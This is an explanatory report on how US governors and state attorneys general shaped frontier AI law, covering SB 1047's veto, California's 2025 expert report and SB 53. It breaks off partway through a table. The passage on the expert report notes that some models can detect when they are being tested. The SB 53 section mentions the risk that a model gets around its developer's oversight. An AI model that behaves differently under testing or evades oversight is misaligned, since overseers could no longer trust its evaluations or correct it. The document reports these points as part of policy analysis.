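# How US governors and state attorneys general have shaped oversight of frontier AI

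## What governors and attorneys general can do about frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. State laws identify these models mainly by how much computation was used to train them. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations over the whole training run. The laws place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and earn more than a set amount each year.

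Few companies can afford to build a frontier AI model. Training one ties up data centers full of specialized chips for weeks or months, and California's first bill on the subject covered only models that cost more than $100 million to produce (Phillips-Robins and Singer, *The State of State AI Law*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so California can regulate most of the American industry where it is based. Other states can regulate the same companies because their residents use the products.

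States began to act on frontier AI because Congress had not. California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was the first state or national bill to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Its backers argued that California should set limits if Congress would not. Congress has since produced many proposals but no general statute. In mid-September 2026, Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Two weeks later, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to pass anything before the November elections, except perhaps a weak measure on electricity costs.

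The federal executive branch has mostly opposed state regulation of AI. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) found that they were increasingly doing so six months later. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a frontier AI bill in July 2026, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" and blamed special interests for the delay, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

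The states have enacted fairly modest rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, foreign and industry rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found the same core duties in nearly every text. A developer must write a safety framework (a document setting out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks), publish at least part of it, assess its models for dangerous capabilities and take steps against the dangers it finds. The bills that became law were lighter than those that failed. Governors had a large influence on which bills became law, and they have several tools for exerting it.

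### The veto

All fifty governors can veto a bill. If the governor does nothing for a set number of days, the bill becomes law in most states and fails in a smaller group, according to the National Governors Association's *Powers and Authority*. The legislature can override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber in 36 states, three-fifths in seven, a simple majority in six, and two-thirds of a joint session in Alaska, according to Ballotpedia's *Veto overrides in state legislatures*. Between 2010 and 2020, governors issued 11,180 full or partial vetoes, and legislatures overrode 579 (5.2%).

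Legislatures override vetoes mostly where the governor's opposing party controls the legislature and either holds a wide margin or needs only a simple majority to override. MultiState, a government-relations firm, found overrides in only nine states in a preliminary count for the 2025–2026 sessions. Kentucky's Republican legislators, who need only a simple majority, overrode nearly every veto by their Democratic governor.

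Unlike Kentucky, the states that matter most for frontier AI, California, New York and Illinois, each have a Democratic governor and a Democratic legislature. Governors still veto bills under one-party control. MultiState ranked Colorado and California, both under Democratic control, first and second for veto rates. Overrides can happen too, and in the same sessions Oklahoma's Republican legislature overrode its Republican governor. In California, however, overrides have almost disappeared. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills sent to him in 2024. According to LAist's *Legislators could override nearly every Newsom veto. Why don’t they?*, 170 of those had passed both chambers with more than the two-thirds needed to override him. LAist dates the last override in California to 1979, while the Los Angeles Times' *Once California’s governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never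 challenge the decision* (2018) describes a run of overrides in 1979 and 1980.

Two political scientists gave LAist different reasons for this restraint. Dan Schnur said legislators are afraid because a governor who loses an override tends to veto more bills, especially those of members who voted for the override. Thad Kousser suggested that legislators are often glad to let the governor kill a bill they would rather not vote against. If Kousser is right, a lopsided vote for a bill is weak evidence that members wanted it to become law.

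Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, told LAist that the custom in the Capitol is to "work things out ahead of time." A sponsor who expects a veto will trim the bill in advance, so counting vetoes misses some of a governor's influence on legislation.

### Signing a bill and changing it

A governor who signs a bill may publish a signing statement, which explains the decision and often asks for changes. The statement is not binding, so courts and agencies apply the text of the statute, and legislators can ignore the requests. However, a sponsor who will need the governor's signature again next year has reason to consider them.

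In New York, the governor requests changes by agreeing to sign a bill if the legislature promises to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that rewrites the first. Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, gives a hypothetical example in its guide *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023). The legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but does not want to be seen vetoing it, so she signs it on the understanding that legislators will set the limit at $12,000 in the next session. Until they do, the limit is $2,000, because the original text is the law. The promise is informal, but Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which anyone had broken one.

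Governor Kathy Hochul has relied on this tool more than any governor before her. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) found that she had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate, and vetoed about one in eight. Her amendments can change a law's central provision. One bill would have created a public database of the owners of limited liability companies, but Hochul's office, citing privacy, negotiated a change that restricted the information to law enforcement and regulators. By then, Democrats had held veto-proof majorities for three sessions and had never used them to override her.

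Opinions differ on whether this helps or harms the bills. Judith Enck, an adviser to two earlier governors, told Bragg and Mellins that Hochul's office always weakens bills. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the senator who sponsored the database bill, still preferred an amendment to a veto, because a sponsor can try later to restore what was cut. Both can be right, since an amended bill can be weaker than the one that passed and still be better than no law.

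Illinois has a more formal version. Under Article IV of the *Constitution of the State of Illinois*, the governor can use an amendatory veto to return a bill with specific recommendations for change. If a majority of the members elected to each house (30 of 59 senators and 60 of 118 representatives) accept the changes, the bill becomes law once the governor certifies that the new text matches the request. To enact the original bill instead, legislators need three-fifths of each house (36 senators and 71 representatives). If they do neither, the bill dies (NPR Illinois, 2003). An Illinois governor therefore has to win recorded votes for the changes before the bill becomes law, whereas a New York governor signs first and negotiates in private.

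### Executive orders and purchasing

An executive order is an instruction from the governor to state agencies. The National Governors Association traces the power to issue one to constitutions, statutes and court decisions, and lists typical uses such as setting up a study commission, reorganizing a department or announcing priorities. A governor can act quickly because an order needs no legislative vote, but a later governor can usually cancel it just as quickly.

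A governor can order a technology department to study outside testing of frontier models, or an agency to use rulemaking powers it already has. The main limit on these orders is that they cannot require a private developer to submit to testing unless the constitution or a statute gives the governor that authority. Governors used emergency powers to close private businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, and even then courts in several states overturned some of the orders, according to MultiState.

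Purchasing rules get around part of this limit. A governor can direct state agencies to buy software only from vendors that meet certain conditions, such as disclosing how they tested a model. These conditions bind only companies that accept a state contract. The pressure on vendors depends on how much the state spends and whether they find it cheaper to keep one version of a product for all customers. Procurement statutes also restrict the conditions an agency may set.

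### The attorney general

Each state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who in most states does not work for the governor. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) counts 43 states in which voters elect the attorney general and five in which the governor appoints one. In Maine the legislature chooses, and in Tennessee the state supreme court does. According to MultiState, an elected attorney general answers to voters and can pursue an independent agenda. The governor and attorney general may belong to different parties, or may disagree even if they share one. So a governor who vetoes an AI bill cannot stop the attorney general from investigating the companies the bill would have covered.

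Attorneys general investigate AI companies mostly under consumer-protection law. Every state has authorized its attorney general to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. Most of these statutes predate modern AI, but they are broad. Even without an AI statute, an attorney general can argue that a company deceived the public by advertising a chatbot as safe for children when it knew otherwise.

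A case often starts with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that most attorneys general can issue before filing a lawsuit. NAAG's *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021) notes that many can use it to require sworn statements and written answers. Ordinary litigants have to sue before they can demand these. According to NAAG, the attorney general may then settle with the company, sometimes without going to court, or sue for an injunction, civil penalties and repayment to consumers.

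A settlement can impose duties that no legislature has passed, but only on the company that signed it. Consumer law is much better suited to cases where a product has misled or hurt its users than to a catastrophe that has not happened or a model that a developer uses only internally.

Charity law gives attorneys general a second way to oversee AI developers, but only where a nonprofit is involved. A nonprofit corporation must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and the attorney general enforces that duty. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, they can pursue directors who breach their obligations, dissolve the organization, and reach settlements that require reforms, regular reports or outside monitoring. Attorneys general have long used this authority to review sales of charitable hospitals to for-profit owners. The authority matters for frontier AI because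 OpenAI began as a nonprofit.

Attorneys general get their newest power from AI statutes such as California's SB 53, which make the attorney general the official who sues developers for violations. Under these laws, the attorney general can enforce only the duties written in the statute and decides which cases justify the cost.

### How federal law can displace state law

Valid federal law can override any of these powers. Lawyers call this preemption, and it is express when Congress writes it into a statute. For example, a June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have set federal rules and blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States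 for 3 Years* (2026). The scope of such a clause depends on its wording, so a ban on state laws about developing models may not affect a state law about how schools use them.

Under conflict preemption, a federal law overrides a state law, even without an express preemption clause, if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. For example, if a federal statute required developers to keep the results of certain weapons-related tests secret and a state required them to publish all test results, the state rule would be unenforceable for those secret results. A bill that Congress has only debated does not override state law.

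The dormant Commerce Clause can limit states even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it unduly. If Illinois required safety audits only from developers based outside Illinois, a court would almost certainly strike the law down. If it required them from every developer that does business in the state, a challenger would have the much harder task of showing that the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed the local benefit.

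### Brake, accelerant and testbed

Three terms help in judging how an official used these powers. Each depends on a comparison with either the bill the legislature passed or what the company had planned.

An official acts as a brake if their decision blocks, delays or weakens a safety duty that the legislature approved, or limits it to fewer companies. An official acts as an accelerant if their decision makes companies face a duty sooner than they otherwise would have, or a stricter one than the bill or the companies' own plans contained.

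An official runs a testbed if a rule in force produces evidence, such as incident reports, audit findings or court rulings, and somebody else uses that evidence to write or change a rule. CSIS calls the states "test beds" because they have tried out different bills, but the fate of a bill is evidence of what legislators and governors will accept, not of whether the rule makes anyone safer. Dougherty reports that the Illinois bill followed the models of California and New York, but copying alone doesn't meet the definition, because a legislature can copy a text before anyone knows how it works.

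Whether a governor's decision held back or advanced oversight can also depend on when it is judged. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 plainly held it back that autumn. But he also commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 three months later. If the report brought that law about sooner or made it stronger, then within a year the veto had helped advance oversight. Chapter amendments are similarly hard to judge, because their effect depends on what the governor would have done without the deal. Hochul's amendment held back oversight if she would otherwise have signed the bill as it stood, but if she would have vetoed it, the amendment is the reason a law exists.

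## Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the expert report that followed

SB 1047 would have let California regulate the most expensive AI models before training, before release and for as long as developers offered them. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and the same day he asked three academics to help the state find another approach.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed most of its duties on anyone who trained a "covered model," defined as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would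 have reset the computing thresholds every year, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms," which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a serious crime. Other comparably grave harms counted too, but no harm counted if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

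Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol (later laws call this a safety framework). A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to describe tests, safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted version and show the attorney general the full one on request.

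The strictest rule, which applied next, barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The rule therefore also applied to models that a company used only internally. Developers did not need a state permit, but the attorney general could sue any that broke the rule.

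The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, publish a redacted audit report, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It would have protected employees, including contractors and unpaid safety advisers, from retaliation for taking concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. This protection covered warnings about a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. Cloud operators would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

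SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have risen to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages and injunctions. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance.

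### What the sponsor had already cut

Wiener, who introduced the bill, had weakened it before it reached Newsom. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the last large round of changes. It was written by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three groups that sponsored the bill. Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. He removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care," the usual standard in negligence law. Other changes strengthened the bill by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports and by making the state's rules for auditors binding.

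The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but the final text still allowed an injunction before anyone was hurt. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, overstated the change when it reported that Wiener had eliminated the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

The Senate had first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In late August the Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly has 80 members, so 48 votes fell six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Most bills that Newsom vetoed that year had passed both chambers with that two-thirds majority.

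### Who supported it and who opposed it

The AI industry was divided. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. It valued the requirement to be honest about safety protocols, since nothing stopped developers from misleading people about their protocols or test results. It expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. But it worried that auditors might lose sight of the core safety issues and that the attorney general might overuse injunctions.

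On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. It also warned that engineers and companies would leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The warning about departures was also weak because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company had its headquarters, so a company that moved to Texas and still served Californians would have gained little. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, ThePrint reported.

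Researchers also disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, joined colleagues in calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They stressed that the bill created no licensing system. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill's penalties and limits on open-source development would harm innovation across the country, according to CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*.

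Li's complaint about open-source development was the hardest to settle. Some developers, such as Meta, publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and change it. Mark Surman, president of Firefox maker Mozilla, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*) that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable for what someone else turned the model into. The amendments partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and by not holding a developer responsible for harm its model had not caused or materially enabled. However, the protocol still had to cover the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. This duty would have weighed more heavily on open developers, because a company can prevent most such changes only if it keeps its weights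 private. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether published weights make catastrophic misuse more likely.

Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. After the August amendments, two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote again that the bill was better but still wrong. They supported its whistleblower protections and public reporting, but objected that a California restriction could not stop a developer in another state from publishing a dangerous model, which Californians could then download. They also argued that the science of testing AI models was too immature to support such a restrictive law.

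### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the main argument of OpenAI and the members of Congress. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. He agreed with Wiener that developers should adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences, but he objected to the bill's criteria for choosing targets and to the evidence behind the bill.

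Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might be equally or more dangerous. He gave no example, but the bill did leave a gap. The state could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum training cost, so a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier definition also covered models below 10²⁶ operations that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those above it. The minimum cost protected smaller developers and created the gap that Newsom criticized. That gap was a reason to extend the law to more models, but it does not explain why the largest ones should go without rules in the meantime.

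Newsom preferred to regulate AI by how people use it. He complained that SB 1047 did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed "stringent standards" on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was right that the duties did not vary with use, so a company whose model only drafted emails would still have needed a protocol and an audit.

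But a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model can draft emails for one customer and help another plan a cyberattack, and the second customer will not disclose the plan. Use-based rules suit products such as hiring software, where the employer knows what the system is for. They also take effect late, because nobody can measure how people use a model until after its release. SB 1047 imposed duties before training, so it needed a test that a company could apply by then. Developers can estimate a model's training computation that early.

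Newsom's third objection was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." The objection applies best to the rule against releasing a dangerous model. If, as Lofgren and Eshoo argued, reliable tests did not exist, a developer could not know whether a model's risk was unreasonable, and a court would have struggled to decide. It is a poor argument against published protocols, audits and incident reports, which would have produced some of the missing evidence. Anthropic had similarly told Newsom that the bill would push companies to develop the science of reducing risk.

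In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement showed that the bill had expert support, but other experts opposed it, and expert support did not make the tests any more reliable. Wiener also said that the veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted a law that covered small models in dangerous settings and exempted large ones in harmless settings, but he proposed no text for such a law. Wiener said the governor's office had not raised these concerns while there was still time to change the bill, despite what he has described as a custom of working things out ahead of time.

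Wiener's broader reply was that the veto left developers with nothing but voluntary commitments, which no one could enforce.

### What Newsom did instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess the threats generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The office was already working with frontier developers on risks to the energy system, and Newsom told it to study water systems in the coming year and communications networks soon after, according to the governor's office (*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). These measures expanded the state's work on the harms SB 1047 had listed, but unlike SB 1047, they did not require developers to test or change their models.

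The same announcement named the three experts who would help develop "workable guardrails": Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li's appointment drew attention because she had campaigned against SB 1047 and ran World Labs, an AI startup that had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. Her involvement made it reasonable to expect a report hostile to regulation.

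### What the experts concluded

The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and issued the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state draws on developers' knowledge of their own models but has ways to check what they say.

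The expert group did not produce the trajectory analysis that Newsom had found missing. It relied mostly on an existing international review of AI's capabilities and risks, led by Bengio, which found that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. But the group argued that governments can act without such an analysis, because good policy can draw on forecasts, simulations and history as well as observed harms. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode, it wrote, to know that it would do great damage. The group also recommended that where evidence is thin, the state adopt rules that generate more of it. This undercut Newsom's third objection, since much of SB 1047 would have generated such evidence.

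Bommasani and colleagues also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Some models could detect when someone was testing them, so tests might understate the danger.

#### Lessons from other industries

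Much of the report draws on history. Tobacco companies confirmed through their own research that smoking was harmful, then paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on each pack, and weak federal regulation displaced stronger state efforts. The full record came out through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement between the four largest companies and 52 state and territorial attorneys general. Oil companies likewise modeled global warming accurately while telling the public the science was uncertain. The experts concluded that companies should disclose what they know about risks and that outsiders should be able to verify it.

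The report drew a lesson about timing from the early internet. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and in 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of control to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines. By the time the internet became commercial, its security flaws were very hard to remove. The report also cited seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as examples of regulation that had made products safer without ruining an industry.

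Some respondents to the draft objected that AI companies already publish far more about their risks than tobacco or oil companies did, and that the cases were mostly policy successes. The experts replied to the first objection that they were not attributing the same motives to AI developers. AI developers are also often unsure what their own models can do, whereas tobacco and oil companies hid fairly conclusive evidence. Disclosure alone would therefore reveal less than it did in those industries, which strengthens the case for outside testing.

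#### Transparency, outside testing and reporting

The experts cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. The average score was 31% for disclosing measures to reduce risk and 15% for disclosing the effects of models after release. The experts wanted more public information about training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and how people use the models.

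The experts also wanted outsiders to test the models, since independent researchers are more numerous and diverse than a company's own staff and have no commercial tie to it. Many companies' terms of service discouraged this work by allowing the companies to ban or sue people who probed their models for flaws. The experts suggested a safe harbor, a legal protection for good-faith safety research like the one that security researchers have. Unlike the audit in SB 1047, which would have checked whether a company had complied with the law, a safe harbor lets researchers examine the model itself, though it does not require anyone to do so.

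The report proposed requiring developers to report certain incidents to the government and letting users report them voluntarily. It recommended starting with a short list of reportable events, because an overly broad one would bury the serious reports, and revising the list as officials learn more. The experts acknowledged that companies in other fields often fail to report even when the law requires it. They also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report serious risks even if no law has been broken, since a company can violate its own safety policy without breaking any law. They discussed extending this protection to contractors but left the decision to legislators.

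#### Which models to cover

The experts agreed with part of Newsom's criticism of thresholds. They wrote that training computation is a poor measure of risk because it doesn't reflect how people use a model, and because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. They recommended against using it alone, but thought it could work as an easy first filter, followed by closer scrutiny, because a company can calculate it early and outsiders can sometimes check it.

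The report found tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and measures of its real-world impact more promising in principle. Neither was ready, because experts had not agreed on which tests to trust and developers of open models often cannot tell who uses them. The report also warned against ordinary measures of company size, such as head count, since a small company can build a powerful model. Its firmest advice was that officials should be able to replace the measure as well as adjust its threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let them change only the threshold.

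### What survived from the bill

The report revived most of SB 1047's methods for monitoring developers but none of its direct limits on their conduct.

| Subject | SB 1047 | The 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Write, follow and publish a protocol | Publish more about safety, security and testing |
| Outside checks | Annual compliance audit | Independent testing, with legal protection for testers |
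| Incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Mandatory reports by developers, voluntary ones by users |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protect reports of serious risk; contractors left open |
| Coverage | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Computation as a first filter, with other measures |
| Shutdown | Required capability | No proposal |
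| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary use | No proposal |
| Penalties | Up to 30% of training computation cost | No proposal |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | No proposal |
| Cloud operators | Identify large customers | No proposal |

The experts had set out to describe principles and never assessed whether a shutdown requirement would work or what penalty would deter a large company, so the omissions do not show that they rejected these ideas. But legislators could now cite the governor's own experts to support disclosure and reporting, and could not cite them to support shutdowns or a bar on release. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, sought to carry out the report's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor." California took up shutdown powers and outside testing again in 2026.

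## California's SB 53: what it requires and what its first year showed

Wiener took up the experts' advice within weeks, announcing in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* in July 2025 that he would expand SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. The Assembly passed it in September by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Both votes exceeded two-thirds, a threshold SB 1047 had not reached in the Assembly. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

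SB 53 leaves each large company to write its own safety rules. The state can fine a company that breaks those rules, misleads the public about them, or fails to publish or report what the law requires.

### Who is covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above it. The count includes any later training the developer adds, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup with a model over the threshold and $50 million in revenue would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

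Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the revenue test. They quoted a warning from the governor's experts that small companies can build risky models, in a letter excerpted in the California Legislature's Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The objection was sound, though it would have been more persuasive from groups that wanted a broader law. Legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future. They required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but only the legislature can change them.

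Outsiders also cannot easily tell which companies the law covers, because developers do not have to disclose how much computation they used. The San Francisco Public Press listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

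### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

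The statute sets no minimum for any of these. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. A company that skips an outside test of a dangerous model breaks the law only if it had promised one, which gives companies a reason to promise little. They can also legally weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

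Anthropic supported the bill despite these limits. It told legislators that, without the bill, competition might push developers to cut back their existing safety and disclosure programs. Companies can still cut back under SB 53, but they must disclose it publicly.

### Reports on models and their risks

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report includes the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

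Companies may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each kind of redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not give the attorney general a right to see that text on request, so the attorney general would have to use ordinary investigative powers to obtain it.

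SB 53 does not require a public report on a model that a company uses only internally, but a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

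### Incident reports

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature an anonymized summary each year.

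The trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The statute largely addresses this concern by requiring only a short description and letting the developer amend the report later.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. The statute has no rule for counting violations. Its penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it.

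SB 53's $1 million fine is for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework, and other laws still apply to any deaths. The San Francisco Public Press's calculation that the fine comes to $20,000 per life for an event that kills 50 people is therefore misleading. But the fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company that expects a delayed release to cost more than the fine has little financial reason to wait, though it may still fear the publicity of a lawsuit.

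### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees," meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a violation of the act. They are also protected if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and report on its use to officers and directors every quarter.

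If a covered employee sues for retaliation and shows that their disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

Critics think SB 53's whistleblower protections cover too few employees. According to LawAI, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Neither protection extends to contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. LawAI also finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include most staff who work on security or safety, or only a few specialists.

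The threshold for a reportable danger is also high. An employee must reasonably believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. Contrary to a December 2025 report in the San Francisco Public Press, the law does protect warnings given before harm occurs, because a catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable and may not have happened yet. However, an employee with partial information may struggle to show that the danger was large enough.

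The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would not deter a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee might, but Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* warned that unclear remedies would make such cases long and expensive. According to LawAI, the attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene if an employee reports a grave danger that breaks no law.

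Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, defended the narrower scope to the San Francisco Public Press. He said developers feared that broader protection would expose trade secrets and invite unfair accusations. The trade groups wanted no special rules, since California already protected employees who reported illegal conduct. But existing law did not protect employees who reported dangers that broke no law, and such reports matter more in an industry with few safety rules.

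### What the negotiations removed

Legislators weakened the bill in its last weeks, mostly through amendments dated September 5, 2025. The Assembly committee attributed the changes to opponents' concerns.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
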